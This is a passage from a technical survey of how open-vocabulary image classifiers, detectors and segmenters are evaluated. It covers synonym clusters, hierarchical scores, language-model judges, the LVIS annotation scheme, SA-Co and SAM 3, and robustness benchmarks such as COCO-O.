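ConceptGraphs (GPT) comes first on synonyms and last on the full ranking on all three collections. It prompts GPT-4o for a short description of each object and uses the vector of that description. This often puts a correct name near the top but leaves the rest of the ranking disordered. The synonym score should matter more to someone who needs one name per object, but the full ranking may matter more for searching a scene with many different words.

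Allowing five answers is lenient, but Kassab and colleagues defend it by arguing that even 11 labels can miss a good name. In one case the first answer, "smart board screen", was missing from the object's labels but appeared in a neighbouring object's, so it counted as clutter. The top five answers included "smart board", which was on the object's list. The number of answers allowed also affects how methods compare. ConceptGraphs (GPT) leads the ordinary version of ConceptGraphs by 19 points on Replica when only the first answer counts, but by 6 when five count.

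It would take a lot of work to collect names like this for a large dataset. Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, had a model do it for imSitu, a set of about 126,000 photographs labelled with 504 verbs. Each photograph has one official verb, so a model that answers "teaching" is wrong if the key has "lecturing". Their method has three steps:

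1. Llama-3.2-90B, an open model from Meta, lists every verb that suits a photograph. The method keeps those among imSitu's 504 verbs and adds the official one.
2. A smaller Llama model turns each pair of photograph and verb into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs, first within each verb and then across verbs.

An answer counts as correct if it appears in any cluster that contains the photograph. The vectors depend on both the picture and the verb, so two verbs can share a cluster in one kind of scene but not in another. This partly answers the objection that similar words may not both fit the image.

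The new rule raised the accuracy of their best trained classifier from 56.0 to 72.1 per cent. Of that gain, 5.4 points came from verbs in the same cluster as the official one, and the other 10.7 came from verbs that describe the scene from a different perspective, such as "performing" for a band that is also "marching". A dictionary of synonyms would miss most of these, and accepting WordNet synonyms raised accuracy only to 58.4 per cent.

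The clusters also changed how some systems ranked. Under exact matching, a trained ResNet-50 classifier scored 30.5 per cent and Llama-3.2-90B, answering without a list, scored 17.2. With clusters, the ResNet scored 43.2 and Llama 48.9. This comparison favours Llama, because the clusters come from verbs that the same model suggested when given the list. Yao and colleagues left out the cluster score for Llama's answers with the list, but its answers without the list are likely to show many of the same verb preferences.

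### Right but too general

Some answers are true but say less than the user wanted, such as "conifer" for a Norway spruce. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues give these partial credit by finding the answer and the key in a taxonomy. For each one, they take the set of categories on the path from the top of the tree down to it. Hierarchical precision (hP) is the share of the answer's path that is correct, and hierarchical recall (hR) is the share of the key's path that the answer covers:

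hP = |path(answer) ∩ path(key)| / |path(answer)|

hR = |path(answer) ∩ path(key)| / |path(key)|

They combine the two into a single score, hF = 2 · hP · hR / (hP + hR). Suppose the key is "red fox" and its path is thing, animal, mammal, canid, fox, red fox:

| Answer | hP | hR | hF |
|---|---|---|---|
| red fox | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| fox | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.91 |
| grey fox | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.83 |
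| wolf | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.73 |
| animal | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.50 |

A vague answer has perfect precision (hP) but low recall (hR), so a model cannot get a good combined score by always answering "animal". However, the false answer "wolf" still gets a higher combined score than the true answer "animal". A user who wants to avoid false statements should look at hP, and one who needs the species should look at hR as well.

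In tests on species photographs, the combined score changed the ranking of eight models. GPT-4 named the exact species most often, 14.4 per cent of the time, but came second on the combined score to Qwen-VL-Chat, which named the exact species only 1.2 per cent of the time. LLaVA rose from last place to third because its answers were general and seldom fell outside the right branch. All eight combined scores were between 0.41 and 0.46, so small errors in scoring could change the order.

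Such errors are likely, because a program has to match each free-text answer to a place in the taxonomy. To check this matching, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues placed 416 answers by hand. Their best method, which combines word matching with CLIP's text vectors, chose the same place for 47.1 per cent of them. Many of its other choices were close, and the average hF between its choices and the manual ones was 0.80. But it put "Strawberry poison frog" under "animals" when the key was "strawberry poison-dart frog", so a nearly perfect answer would get the low recall of a vague one.

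The taxonomy can also distort the score, because every step down the tree has the same weight, even though a step may separate very different things in one branch and nearly identical things in another. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues suggest that experts could weight the steps.

### Free text and language-model judges

If no taxonomy is available, one option is to ask a language model whether an answer fits the key. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, compared this with other ways of scoring free text. They asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" on ten datasets and scored the answers in four ways:

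- **Text inclusion** checks whether the key's exact label appears in the answer.
- **Llama inclusion** asks a small Llama model whether the answer fits the label.
- **Semantic similarity** compares the text vectors of the whole answer and the label.
- **Concept similarity** splits the answer into parts and uses the part closest to the label, so extra words do less harm.

The scores differ most when the answer key is very specific. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 100, over two datasets of car and aircraft models. CLIP retrieval is an older method that finds the closest caption in a database.

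| Model | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 32.4 |
| Idefics2 8B | 0.0 | 67.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2 8B | 2.3 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| CLIP retrieval | 7.0 | 18.1 | 56.1 |

LLaVA-OneVision 7B never gives the exact label. The Llama judge ranks it first of 13 models and concept similarity ranks it last, probably because it gives answers such as "car", which the judge accepts. Its score of 76.7 is higher than the 51.7 CLIP gets with the full list of names, though CLIP has to pick the exact model of car or aircraft.

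Concept similarity has a different flaw. For a caprese salad, it scores "creamy sauce" higher than "food", although only "food" is true. Conti and colleagues therefore use the two scores together. They call an answer "correct but generic" if it passes the judge but has low similarity to the label, and "wrong but specific" if it fails the judge but has high similarity. They chose the cut-offs arbitrarily, so the size of each group is only a rough guide.

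Models sometimes give vague answers when they could give specific ones. When Conti and colleagues named the subject in the question, for example by asking for the type of flower, an average of 12.5 per cent of generic responses became specific. Adding "Be specific" made the answers worse.

Yao and colleagues checked answers to 100 imSitu photographs by hand to find out how well judges agree with people. The table gives the percentage of top answers that each method accepted. The first two systems are trained classifiers, and the other three answered without a list of verbs.

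| System | Exact match | Verb clusters | GPT-4o mini as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, trained on imSitu | 62 | 79 | 88 | 82 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 48 | 77 | 61 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 6 | 23 | 36 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 12 | 55 | 70 | 55 |

Exact matching was too strict for every system, and the judge was too lenient. The clusters were usually closest to people's decisions, but they scored GPT-4o mini 13 points too low, possibly because Llama, which supplied the verbs for the clusters, left out some good verbs that GPT-4o mini used. People also preferred Llama-3.2-90B to the ResNet, so Llama's role in building the clusters does not fully explain why the two models changed order under cluster scoring.

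A judge that is too generous to every system can still rank them correctly. On top answers, GPT-4o's rankings had correlations with people's of 0.76 to 0.98 over four runs, compared with 0.76 for the clusters' rankings. However, two runs with the same prompt gave 0.91 and 0.76. GPT-4o agreed with people on whether each top answer was right slightly more than the clusters did in three of the four runs. When models gave five answers each, the clusters agreed with people more than GPT-4o did in every run. With only 100 photographs, these comparisons cannot show that one method is better in general.

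The clusters at least give the same answer the same score every time, and they need no further work once they exist. SHOE has the same advantages because its language models rate each pair of words once, and later evaluations look up the rating in a table. This removes random variation between runs, but a mistaken rating stays in the table and affects every model tested with it.

A score can also convert free text back into one of the benchmark's names. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, did this for ImageNet by choosing the class whose text vector was closest to that of the answer. They compared the result with asking each model to choose from the full list. Accuracy on ImageNet's original labels is in per cent:

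| Model | Chooses from the list | Answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 62.0 |

Of these three models, InternVL3.5 scores highest with the list of classes and lowest without it. Half of the models that Kisel and colleagues tested did better without the list, contrary to an earlier study that matched free answers by their exact wording. LLaVA-OneVision scored low with the list partly because some of its answers were not on it. Converting those answers to the closest class raised its score from 43.4 to 52.7. The conversion can also hide vagueness, because it turns even a general answer like "dog" into a specific class, which may happen to be right.

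A different problem arises when the model names another object in the photograph. Conti and colleagues used an image-tagging model to list everything in each picture and found that 30 to 60 per cent of the answers marked wrong closely matched one of the tags. The tagging model also makes mistakes, so some of these answers may have been false. Accepting synonyms or using a taxonomy would not make "bed" count as correct when the answer key has "bedroom", because the two words name different things that are both in view.

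Errors in the answer key have a similar effect. When Kisel and colleagues scored Qwen3-VL's free answers against a revised set of ImageNet labels, its accuracy rose 8 points, from 68.7 to 76.7 per cent, which is more than the 4.8-point difference between choosing from the list and answering freely.

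## Annotating an open vocabulary: LVIS and SA-Co

Synonyms and taxonomies help with scoring when a model gives one answer per image. A detector returns many boxes, and scoring a box labeled "fox" requires annotations that show where the foxes are and which images have none. Annotators can't record this for every name a user might type, so building a large benchmark requires choosing which names to check in which images.

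### Why correct detections count as false

COCO's 80 categories do not overlap, so each object fits at most one of them. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) introduced *LVIS*, a dataset with a thousand categories, and pointed out that overlaps are unavoidable at that size. A toy deer is both a toy and a deer, every car is a vehicle, and a backpack is also a rucksack. If the annotators wrote only "toy", "vehicle" and "backpack", a detector that answers "deer", "car" and "rucksack" gets three false positives, even though all three answers are correct.

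Checking every category in every image would be a remedy, but for the 164,000 images and 1,000 categories planned for LVIS, it would take 164 million decisions, or about 52 years of nonstop work at ten seconds each. Annotators would also disagree about many of those decisions. SA-Co, a newer benchmark from Meta, has 207,000 phrases and 121,000 images and videos, or about 25 billion possible pairs. Its ground-truth labels cover just over three million of them, roughly one in 8,000.

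### How LVIS checks each category in a different set of images

Gupta and colleagues treat LVIS as a collection of small datasets, one per category, which they call a federated dataset. Each category c needs two sets of images:

- The positive set P_c contains images in which annotators have outlined every instance of c.
- The negative set N_c contains images in which annotators have confirmed that c does not appear.

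The scoring program judges detections of c only in these two sets. It ignores a "deer" box in any other image, because nobody checked whether that image contains a deer. Annotators build the sets in six stages:

1. Annotators take turns marking one object of a category that nobody has marked in the image yet, choosing its name from a list. They stop when the image has been skipped three times. The stage runs twice, and a category stays only if it turns up both times.
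2. Five annotators compare the marked object with the category's definition and mark every other instance in the image.
3. One annotator draws a detailed mask for each marked object.
4. Up to five others rate the mask, and two rejections send it back to stage 3.
5. Up to five annotators look for instances without a mask. At least four must agree that there are none.
6. For the negative set, annotators look at random images outside the positive set. If any one of up to five sees the category, the image is rejected.

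In 9 per cent of cases, stage 5 reveals objects without masks, often in a crowd. The scoring program then does not count extra boxes in that image as false positives, but it still penalizes the detector for failing to find objects that have masks.

Suppose a detector returns four boxes for "deer", and one photograph shows two real deer:

| Confidence | What the box surrounds | If every image counts | LVIS |
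|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A toy deer with only the label "toy" | False | Ignored |
| 0.90 | The first real deer | Correct | Correct |
| 0.80 | A goat, in an image from the negative set | False | False |
| 0.70 | The second real deer | Correct | Correct |

If every image counts, average precision is (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.5. Under the LVIS rules it is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. The program repeats this at several IoU thresholds and averages over all categories.

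The detector is not given the list of which images count for which category, so it has to search every image for every category. LVIS merges synonyms such as "backpack" and "rucksack" into one category but keeps broader and narrower categories separate. If annotators outlined a canoe as both "canoe" and "boat", a detector that outputs only "canoe" gets a false negative for "boat".

Gupta and colleagues tested whether such a sparse answer key gives fair scores by scoring three COCO-trained detectors with both COCO's key and the LVIS key. The results differed by less than one point, but COCO's categories do not overlap, so the comparison leaves out cases like the toy deer. They also found that average precision fell by about 2 points when they raised the number of negative images per category from 50 to 5,000.

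Annotators repeated stages 2 to 5 on 5,000 images, and the two rounds agreed well, with an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 means both rounds marked exactly the same objects. Both rounds used the same category list from stage 1, so the score does not measure disagreement about which names apply. Before the first release, Gupta and colleagues reviewed 1,415 categories by hand and removed about 18 per cent, mainly because the objects in them looked too inconsistent. This makes the reference labels cleaner, but users can still type the names of the removed categories.

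### A limit on boxes that rewards the wrong ones

Researchers who test open-vocabulary detectors often train them on the more frequent LVIS categories and treat the rare ones, with at most ten training images each, as novel. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) found that the standard scoring program especially penalized rare categories. It accepted at most 300 boxes per image, while LVIS has 1,203 categories, so a detector could not submit a box for each. Detectors normally submit their most confident boxes, and boxes for common objects displace those for rare ones.

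A small example shows how a detector's developers could exploit this. Suppose the limit is two boxes, and the detector is certain of two people and 80 per cent sure of a bicycle:

| Boxes submitted | Average precision for "person" | Average precision for "bicycle" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One person and the bicycle | 0.5 | 0.8 (expected) | 0.65 |

The second choice replaces a certain detection with an uncertain one, but it scores higher because the mean weights every category equally.

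The same trick works on LVIS. Dave and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most confident boxes per category across the whole dataset before applying the usual limit. This raised a conventional detector's score from 22.6 to 23.8, and its score on rare categories from 12.6 to 15.5, without any change to the detector. They note that new methods typically bring gains of about this size.

Their correction removes the limit per image and instead allows 10,000 boxes per category over the whole dataset. Some reported advances then turned out to be much smaller:

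| Change to the detector | Gain under the old rule | Gain under the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the new training losses | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Best way of retraining the classifier | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Larger network | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The corrected score still ranks each category's boxes separately, so halving the confidence of every "banana" box would not change it. But a user who displays only boxes with confidence above 0.5 would lose nearly all the bananas. Dave and colleagues therefore propose a second score that ranks the boxes of all categories together.

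### Names that are almost right

Most LVIS negatives are easy because annotators drew the images at random, and a random image rarely contains anything that looks like the named object. A hard negative is a name that is wrong for the image but close enough to a right one that a model may confuse them, such as "red car" for a blue car. *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces OVDEval, a benchmark of 20,000 images built around such names. Many of its wrong names differ from the right one only in a colour, a material, a verb, a position or the word "not".

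Yao, Liu and colleagues found that ordinary average precision hardly penalises a detector that cannot tell such names apart. Suppose an image shows a red car and a blue car, and the detector puts both labels on both cars. For "red car", one of its two boxes is correct. Average precision is 1 if the red car ranks first and 0.5 if the blue car does, so a detector that ignored colour would average 0.75. Their own example uses 0.5, which is still high for a detector that has learned nothing about colour.

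Their remedy, NMS-AP, keeps only the most confident box on each annotated object, whatever its label, and then computes average precision as usual. The table gives each detector's score before and after this correction, in per cent:

| Detector | Common objects (COCO) | Relationships | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 55.3 → 52.5 | 35.3 → 10.7 | 67.3 → 52.5 |
| GLIP | 51.3 → 48.9 | 33.2 → 10.0 | 51.8 → 29.3 |
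| FIBER | 49.3 → 46.8 | 31.4 → 14.5 | 57.2 → 28.7 |
| Detic | 45.8 → 45.3 | 7.2 → 6.1 | 29.7 → 27.9 |

The correction barely changes scores for common objects but more than halves three detectors' scores on relationships, where FIBER overtakes Grounding DINO. GLIP labelled the same cat both "cat that is sitting" and "cat that is not sitting". Detic loses little because it already discards duplicate boxes. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), a later paper on negation, uses the same correction. But the correction only makes sense when the names exclude each other. A detector that correctly labelled a canoe as both "canoe" and "boat" would lose one of the two answers.

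Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues (2023), in *The devil is in the fine-grained details*, gave every object its own list of descriptions, one right and five wrong. They made the wrong ones by replacing attributes in the right one, for example changing a lamp from wood to metal. The easiest test uses descriptions of unrelated objects, and the hardest changes a single attribute. They also kept only the most confident box per object. These are the results for five of the eight detectors, in per cent, beside their published scores on rare LVIS categories:

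| Detector | Unrelated descriptions | Three attributes changed | One attribute changed | LVIS rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detic | 69.7 | 18.6 | 11.5 | 39.9 |
| OWLv2 (large) | 63.2 | 42.8 | 25.4 | 34.9 |
| OWL (large) | 65.1 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 31.2 |
| Grounding DINO | 62.7 | 30.1 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| ViLD | 56.6 | 39.9 | 22.1 | 16.8 |

Of the eight detectors, Detic scores highest on rare LVIS categories but lowest when one attribute changes. On the hardest test, it did about as well as if it had found the objects and then picked one of the six descriptions at random, which would give a score of 11.6 (its score on unrelated descriptions divided by six). Bianchi and colleagues suggest that training on large sets of category labels taught Detic to separate kinds of object at the expense of attributes. Colour was the easiest attribute for most detectors, probably because captions mention it often.

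Some of the hardest negatives may be too close to the correct name. The benchmark's 29 colours include "light brown", "brown" and "dark brown", and a reasonable person could accept two of these for the same lamp. The more closely a wrong name resembles the right one, the more the score depends on how the annotators distinguished the two.

### SA-Co and its hard negatives

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) released SA-Co (Segment Anything with Concepts) together with the segmenter SAM 3. Each item pairs an image or video with a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus". The answer key has a mask for every matching object, or records that there are none. As in LVIS, each image has verified answers for only a handful of names. Most of these names match nothing in the image, and many are hard negatives.

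The SA-Co annotation pipeline finds hard negatives in two steps. First, it uses a concept hierarchy or a language model to propose phrases related to an object in the image. For a grey Siamese cat, the hierarchy might supply "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua". Then it gives each phrase to the current version of SAM 3 and keeps those for which SAM 3 wrongly masks the original object.

The Gold split has 168,900 image-phrase pairs, 84 per cent of them negative. It covers seven domains, including web photographs, crowded scenes, sports equipment, and food and drink. Three annotators independently labelled each pair, except the hard negatives, which have only one label each because there are so many of them.

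Carion and colleagues evaluate models on SA-Co by counting only masks with a confidence above 0.5. They do not use average precision because most SA-Co phrases occur only once, which would make an average over phrases mostly noise, and because average precision does not show whether a fixed confidence threshold would work in practice. Instead, they measure two things separately.

The first is how well the model finds and outlines objects when the phrase does apply. A predicted mask is a true positive (TP) if its IoU with an annotated mask is high enough. Other predictions are false positives (FP), and objects the model missed are false negatives (FN). With the counts added up over all positive pairs,

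F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If annotators outlined ten objects and the model returned eight masks, six of them correct, F1 is 12/(12 + 2 + 4), or about 0.67. pmF1 is the average of F1 over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

The second measure is whether the model returns a mask exactly when the phrase applies, however good the mask is. This is a yes-or-no decision for each pair, scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

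MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here the counts refer to whole image-phrase pairs, and TN is the number of negative pairs for which the model correctly returned nothing. The final score multiplies the two:

cgF1 = 100 · pmF1 · MCC

Suppose the phrase applies to the image in 200 of 1,000 pairs. The model returns masks for 180 of these and for 80 of the other 800. It is right for 90 per cent of the pairs, but its MCC is 0.73. If pmF1 is 0.65, cgF1 is about 47. A model that never returned a mask would be right for 80 per cent of the pairs but score 0.

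### How SAM 3 decides whether anything is there

Meta first trained SAM 3's image encoder and text encoder contrastively, as CLIP was, on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. Another component combines the image vectors with those of the phrase. A decoder then uses 200 "queries", each of which can propose one object, with a box, a mask and a score for how well the object matches the phrase.

Judging whether a phrase applies at all often requires the whole scene, whereas outlining an object requires attention to one place. SAM 3 therefore separates the two tasks. A "presence token" estimates whether the concept is anywhere in the image, and each query estimates whether its own region matches, assuming that it is:

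p(query matches phrase) = p(query matches | phrase is present) · p(phrase is present)

If a query scores 0.9 but the presence score is 0.3, their product is 0.27, which is below the threshold, so SAM 3 drops the mask. SAM 3 can therefore indicate that a concept is absent from the image, which a plain CLIP classifier cannot do.

In a test on Gold, adding the presence token raised MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered pmF1 from 65.4 to 63.4 per cent, for a net gain of 1.5 points in cgF1. Training on hard negatives had a much larger effect. In a smaller version of SAM 3, going from no hard negatives to 30 per image raised MCC from 0.44 to 0.68 and left pmF1 almost unchanged, so the model mostly learned when to return nothing.

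### Does "mirror" include the frame?

Even a simple phrase can have several valid readings. People disagree about what is "large" or "cozy", and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. LVIS limits this ambiguity by defining each category. SA-Co has too many phrases for that, so Carion and colleagues compare the model's answer with each of the three annotations of an image-phrase pair in Gold and keep the best score.

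Suppose the glass of a mirror covers 800 pixels and the frame another 200, and the model masks only the glass. Compared with an annotation that includes the frame, the mask has an IoU of 800/1,000 = 0.8, so it counts as correct at seven of the ten thresholds and its F1 averages 0.7. The same mask gets full credit if another annotator outlined only the glass. Returning both masks would produce one false positive whichever annotation was used, so the model has to choose one reading. A mask based on a valid reading that none of the three annotators chose still loses points.

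Committing to a reading does not come naturally to a segmenter. If half the training masks for "mirror" include the frame and half do not, the model lowers its training error by returning both versions with a confidence of 50 per cent each. SAM 3's ambiguity module is meant to prevent this. It contains two "experts" that give their own match scores, and each training example updates only the expert with the smaller error:

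L = min(L₁, L₂)

The experts can then specialise in different readings, and a small classifier learns to predict which expert's output to use. The module reduced overlapping masks by 15 per cent. It selects the reading more likely to be right given its training data, which may not be what a particular user meant.

Carion and colleagues also measured agreement between annotators, who drew the Gold masks without seeing SAM 3's output. For items with three annotations, the researchers scored one annotation against another. Randomly chosen pairs gave a cgF1 of 55.5, while the best-matching pair for each item gave 76.2. More than 20 points therefore depend on whether the scoring allows for different readings. MCC also rose, from 0.87 to 0.99, so annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the phrase applied at all.

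### Human and model scores

The human score for the whole of Gold, including an estimate for the hard negatives, is 72.8. It uses the best-matching pairs and is meant as an upper bound. The table compares it with several models. The last column gives average precision for boxes on LVIS:

| | cgF1 on Gold | MCC | pmF1 (%) | LVIS boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.8 | 0.94 | 77.0 | – |
| SAM 3 | 54.1 | 0.82 | 66.1 | 53.6 |
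| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 24.6 | 0.57 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| DINO-X | 21.3 | 0.38 | 55.2 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 0.29 | 46.1 | – |
| LLMDet (large) | 6.5 | 0.21 | 27.3 | 42.0 |

SAM 3 scores 54.1, which is 74 per cent of the human score. Random pairs of annotators score 55.5, but their score is not based on the best of three annotations, as SAM 3's is, so the similar figures do not show that SAM 3 matches people. It comes closest to people in crowded scenes (61.1 against 70.4) and is furthest behind on a set of everyday concepts such as "bunk bed" and "ballot box" (42.5 against 71.6). Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so its score is a poor guide to current assistants.

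Additional models can close part of the gap. Carion and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to check whether masks are good and whether any objects are missing. When these verifiers replaced SAM 3's presence score and filtered out bad masks, cgF1 rose from 54.0 to 62.3. Most of the gain came from replacing the presence score.

### What short noun phrases leave out

SA-Co allows only a noun with optional modifiers, and SAM 3 does not support more than one or two attributes. This excludes requests such as "the person not wearing gloves" or "the cup to the left of the laptop", so SA-Co does not cover the relationships, positions and negations on which detectors did so badly in OVDEval. It also cannot be used to test whether a user could settle an ambiguity by writing a rule, such as "mirrors, without their frames".

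Annotators could also reject phrases that were too vague to mask, such as "it" or "blue", and phrases they were still unsure about after looking them up. This makes the reference annotations more consistent, but it removes some of the most ambiguous phrases from the benchmark. People would probably disagree more about unfiltered requests from real users than annotators did about the phrases in Gold.

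There are two ways to work around SAM 3's limit on text. Users can draw a box around an example, and adding one example to the phrase raised pmF1 on Gold from 66.4 to 74.6 per cent. A language model can also turn a complicated request into simple phrases, check the masks that SAM 3 returns, and try again. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, the system scored 45.3 on OmniLabel, a test with free-form descriptions, compared with 36.5 for the best earlier result. It still did worse on long descriptions (37.7) than on short ones (53.8).

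### Whether SA-Co favours SAM 3

SAM 3's largest training set has 1.4 billion masks, which an earlier version of SAM 3 proposed and the Llama verifiers checked, without human involvement. For a smaller, high-quality set of 52 million masks, people also corrected the failures. On a set of food images, the process with human corrections took 23 seconds per image-phrase pair, while people working from scratch took 90. The verifiers matched the annotators' majority judgment about as often as an individual annotator did, both on mask quality (77.7 per cent for the verifiers, 75.0 for the individual) and on missing objects (81.1 and 81.8 per cent).

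If the test labels had come from the same process, some of SAM 3's mistakes could have been scored as correct. Annotators avoided this by making the Gold masks from scratch. They used SAM 1, an earlier Meta segmenter that turns clicks into masks, so the outlines may slightly favor models from the same family. Some masks in another split, Bronze, came from SAM 2.

The hard negatives should put SAM 3 at a disadvantage, since the pipeline keeps phrases that an earlier version of it got wrong. ImageNet-A was unfair to ResNets for the same reason. But the released model has since trained on a very large number of such phrases and its competitors have not, so the hard negatives may now favor SAM 3.

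SAM 3's training data also resembles Gold in its phrases and images. Only 7 per cent of Gold's phrases were absent from the model's main training sets. When Carion and colleagues trained a smaller version using only existing public datasets and some extra negatives, it scored 23.7, about the same as OWLv2. Adding the high-quality set raised the score to 45.5. They attribute the gain to the quality of the new labels and their similarity to Gold. SAM 3 also leads on Bronze, where 57 per cent of the phrases were absent from its training data, scoring 42.6 against 12.5 for the next best model. However, its training data also drew on the datasets used to build Bronze.

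SAM 3 leads DINO-X by 1.2 points on LVIS boxes and by about 33 points on Gold. When the image contains what the phrase describes, the difference in pmF1 is only 11 points. The difference in MCC is larger, with SAM 3 at 0.82 and DINO-X at 0.38, so DINO-X mainly loses because it returns masks for things that are not there. This is a real problem for users, but it is also the problem that SAM 3's training was designed to remove. Retraining DINO-X on the same hard negatives, or testing both models on negatives that another team collected, would show how much of the lead comes from the model itself.

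## Open-vocabulary detectors on drawings, damaged photographs and new scenes

Most tests of detectors on unusual images reuse COCO's 80 categories, just as the altered ImageNet sets reuse ImageNet's. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *COCO-O* by searching the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog". It contains 6,782 images of six kinds: paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos, handmade objects, and scenes in rain, snow or fog. The category names are COCO's, but the labelling rule may differ. Handmade objects include toys and origami, so a toy car counts as a "car" in COCO-O, whether or not COCO's annotators would have labelled it that way.

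Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector trained on COCO, scores 37.4 mAP on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Mao and colleagues fitted a line to 11 classic detectors and found a slope of 0.45. They use it to calculate effective robustness, the score beyond what ordinary performance predicts:

effective robustness = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 · mAP on COCO

Faster R-CNN scores about −0.4, very close to the line. Detectors trained on large collections of images and text score well above it, though Mao and colleagues warn that these detectors may have been trained on similar pictures.

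### Three open-vocabulary detectors on COCO-O

Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Robustness of Open-Vocabulary Foundation Object Detectors under Distribution Shifts*, tested three open-vocabulary detectors on COCO-O without further training. OWL-ViT adds box prediction to a CLIP-style image encoder. YOLO-World is a convolutional network built for speed, and Grounding DINO combines image and text vectors at several stages before it predicts boxes. The table gives their mAP:

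| Images | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 26.4 | 39.3 | 48.4 |
| Weather | 19.5 | 37.9 | 33.7 |
| Paintings | 24.5 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Handmade objects | 12.3 | 23.1 | 39.6 |
| Cartoons | 17.2 | 18.4 | 47.5 |
| Tattoos | 7.7 | 10.1 | 41.1 |
| Sketches | 14.6 | 15.0 | 44.9 |
| COCO-O average | 15.97 | 23.42 | 41.52 |

Chhipa and colleagues use the same formula for effective robustness, with the same factor of 0.45:

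- OWL-ViT: 15.97 − 0.45 · 26.4 = 4.1
- YOLO-World: 23.42 − 0.45 · 39.3 = 5.7
- Grounding DINO: 41.52 − 0.45 · 48.4 = 19.7

On average, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World each lose about 40 per cent of their COCO score, while Grounding DINO loses 14 per cent. The losses vary widely between kinds of image. YOLO-World loses only 4 per cent in bad weather but 62 per cent on sketches. Grounding DINO does worst in bad weather, which Mao and colleagues found relatively easy for other detectors.

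### Lists that contain only the right names

For each image, Chhipa and colleagues gave the detector only the names of the categories that appear in the image's labels. If a sketch is labeled only "horse", the detector cannot call the horse a dog, because "dog" is not on the list.

An example with invented confidences shows how much this can help. A detector is run on two sketches, one of a dog and one of a horse. Given both names, it finds the dog with confidence 0.8 and the horse with 0.6, but it also labels the horse "dog" with confidence 0.9. This false box ranks first among the "dog" boxes, so average precision is 0.5 for "dog". It is 1 for "horse", and the mean is 0.75. If the detector is given only the name of the animal in each sketch, the false box never appears and the mean rises to 1, although the detector is no better at telling horses from dogs.

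With this protocol, Chhipa and colleagues measured whether a detector can locate objects that someone has already identified, which removes the open vocabulary from the test. A user who knows what is in each picture may want exactly that, but someone searching a collection for dogs does not know which pictures contain them. In LVIS terms, every category has a positive set of images but no negative set. The protocol therefore cannot reveal whether a detector returns masks for things that are not there, the weakness that lost DINO-X most of its score on SA-Co.

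Image-specific lists also make it harder to compare kinds of image. COCO-O has about 1.6 annotated objects per tattoo image and 5.1 per painting, so the lists for tattoos are probably shorter. If so, a detector has fewer chances to confuse categories on tattoos, and tattoos and paintings could differ more in difficulty than they do in scores.

### Grounding DINO's borrowed baseline

Chhipa and colleagues took Grounding DINO's COCO score of 48.4 from another paper. The usual COCO test gives a detector all 80 category names, so that score probably comes from a harder test than the COCO-O score of 41.52. If so, the gap between the two scores is smaller than the true drop.

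Results on their other two benchmarks suggest that the mismatch goes beyond the lists. COCO-C adds 15 kinds of digital damage to COCO photographs, each at five levels of severity. At the mildest level of brightness change, OWL-ViT scores 23.3 and YOLO-World 33.5, which is 12 to 15 per cent below their scores on undamaged photographs. Grounding DINO scores 26.1, which is 46 per cent below its borrowed baseline, but the most severe level lowers its score by only another 1.2 points. Since strong brightening has so little further effect, slight brightening is unlikely to have nearly halved the score, and most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two papers ran the model.

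COCO-DC, a set of COCO photographs with altered backgrounds, points the same way. The new backgrounds follow a caption, a colour or a texture, or are adversarial, meaning designed to mislead a vision model:

| Detector | Original | Caption | Colour | Texture | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 42.5 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 30.6 | 22.8 |
| YOLO-World | 49.8 | 39.5 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 24.6 |
| Grounding DINO | 40.4 | 42.6 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 34.7 |

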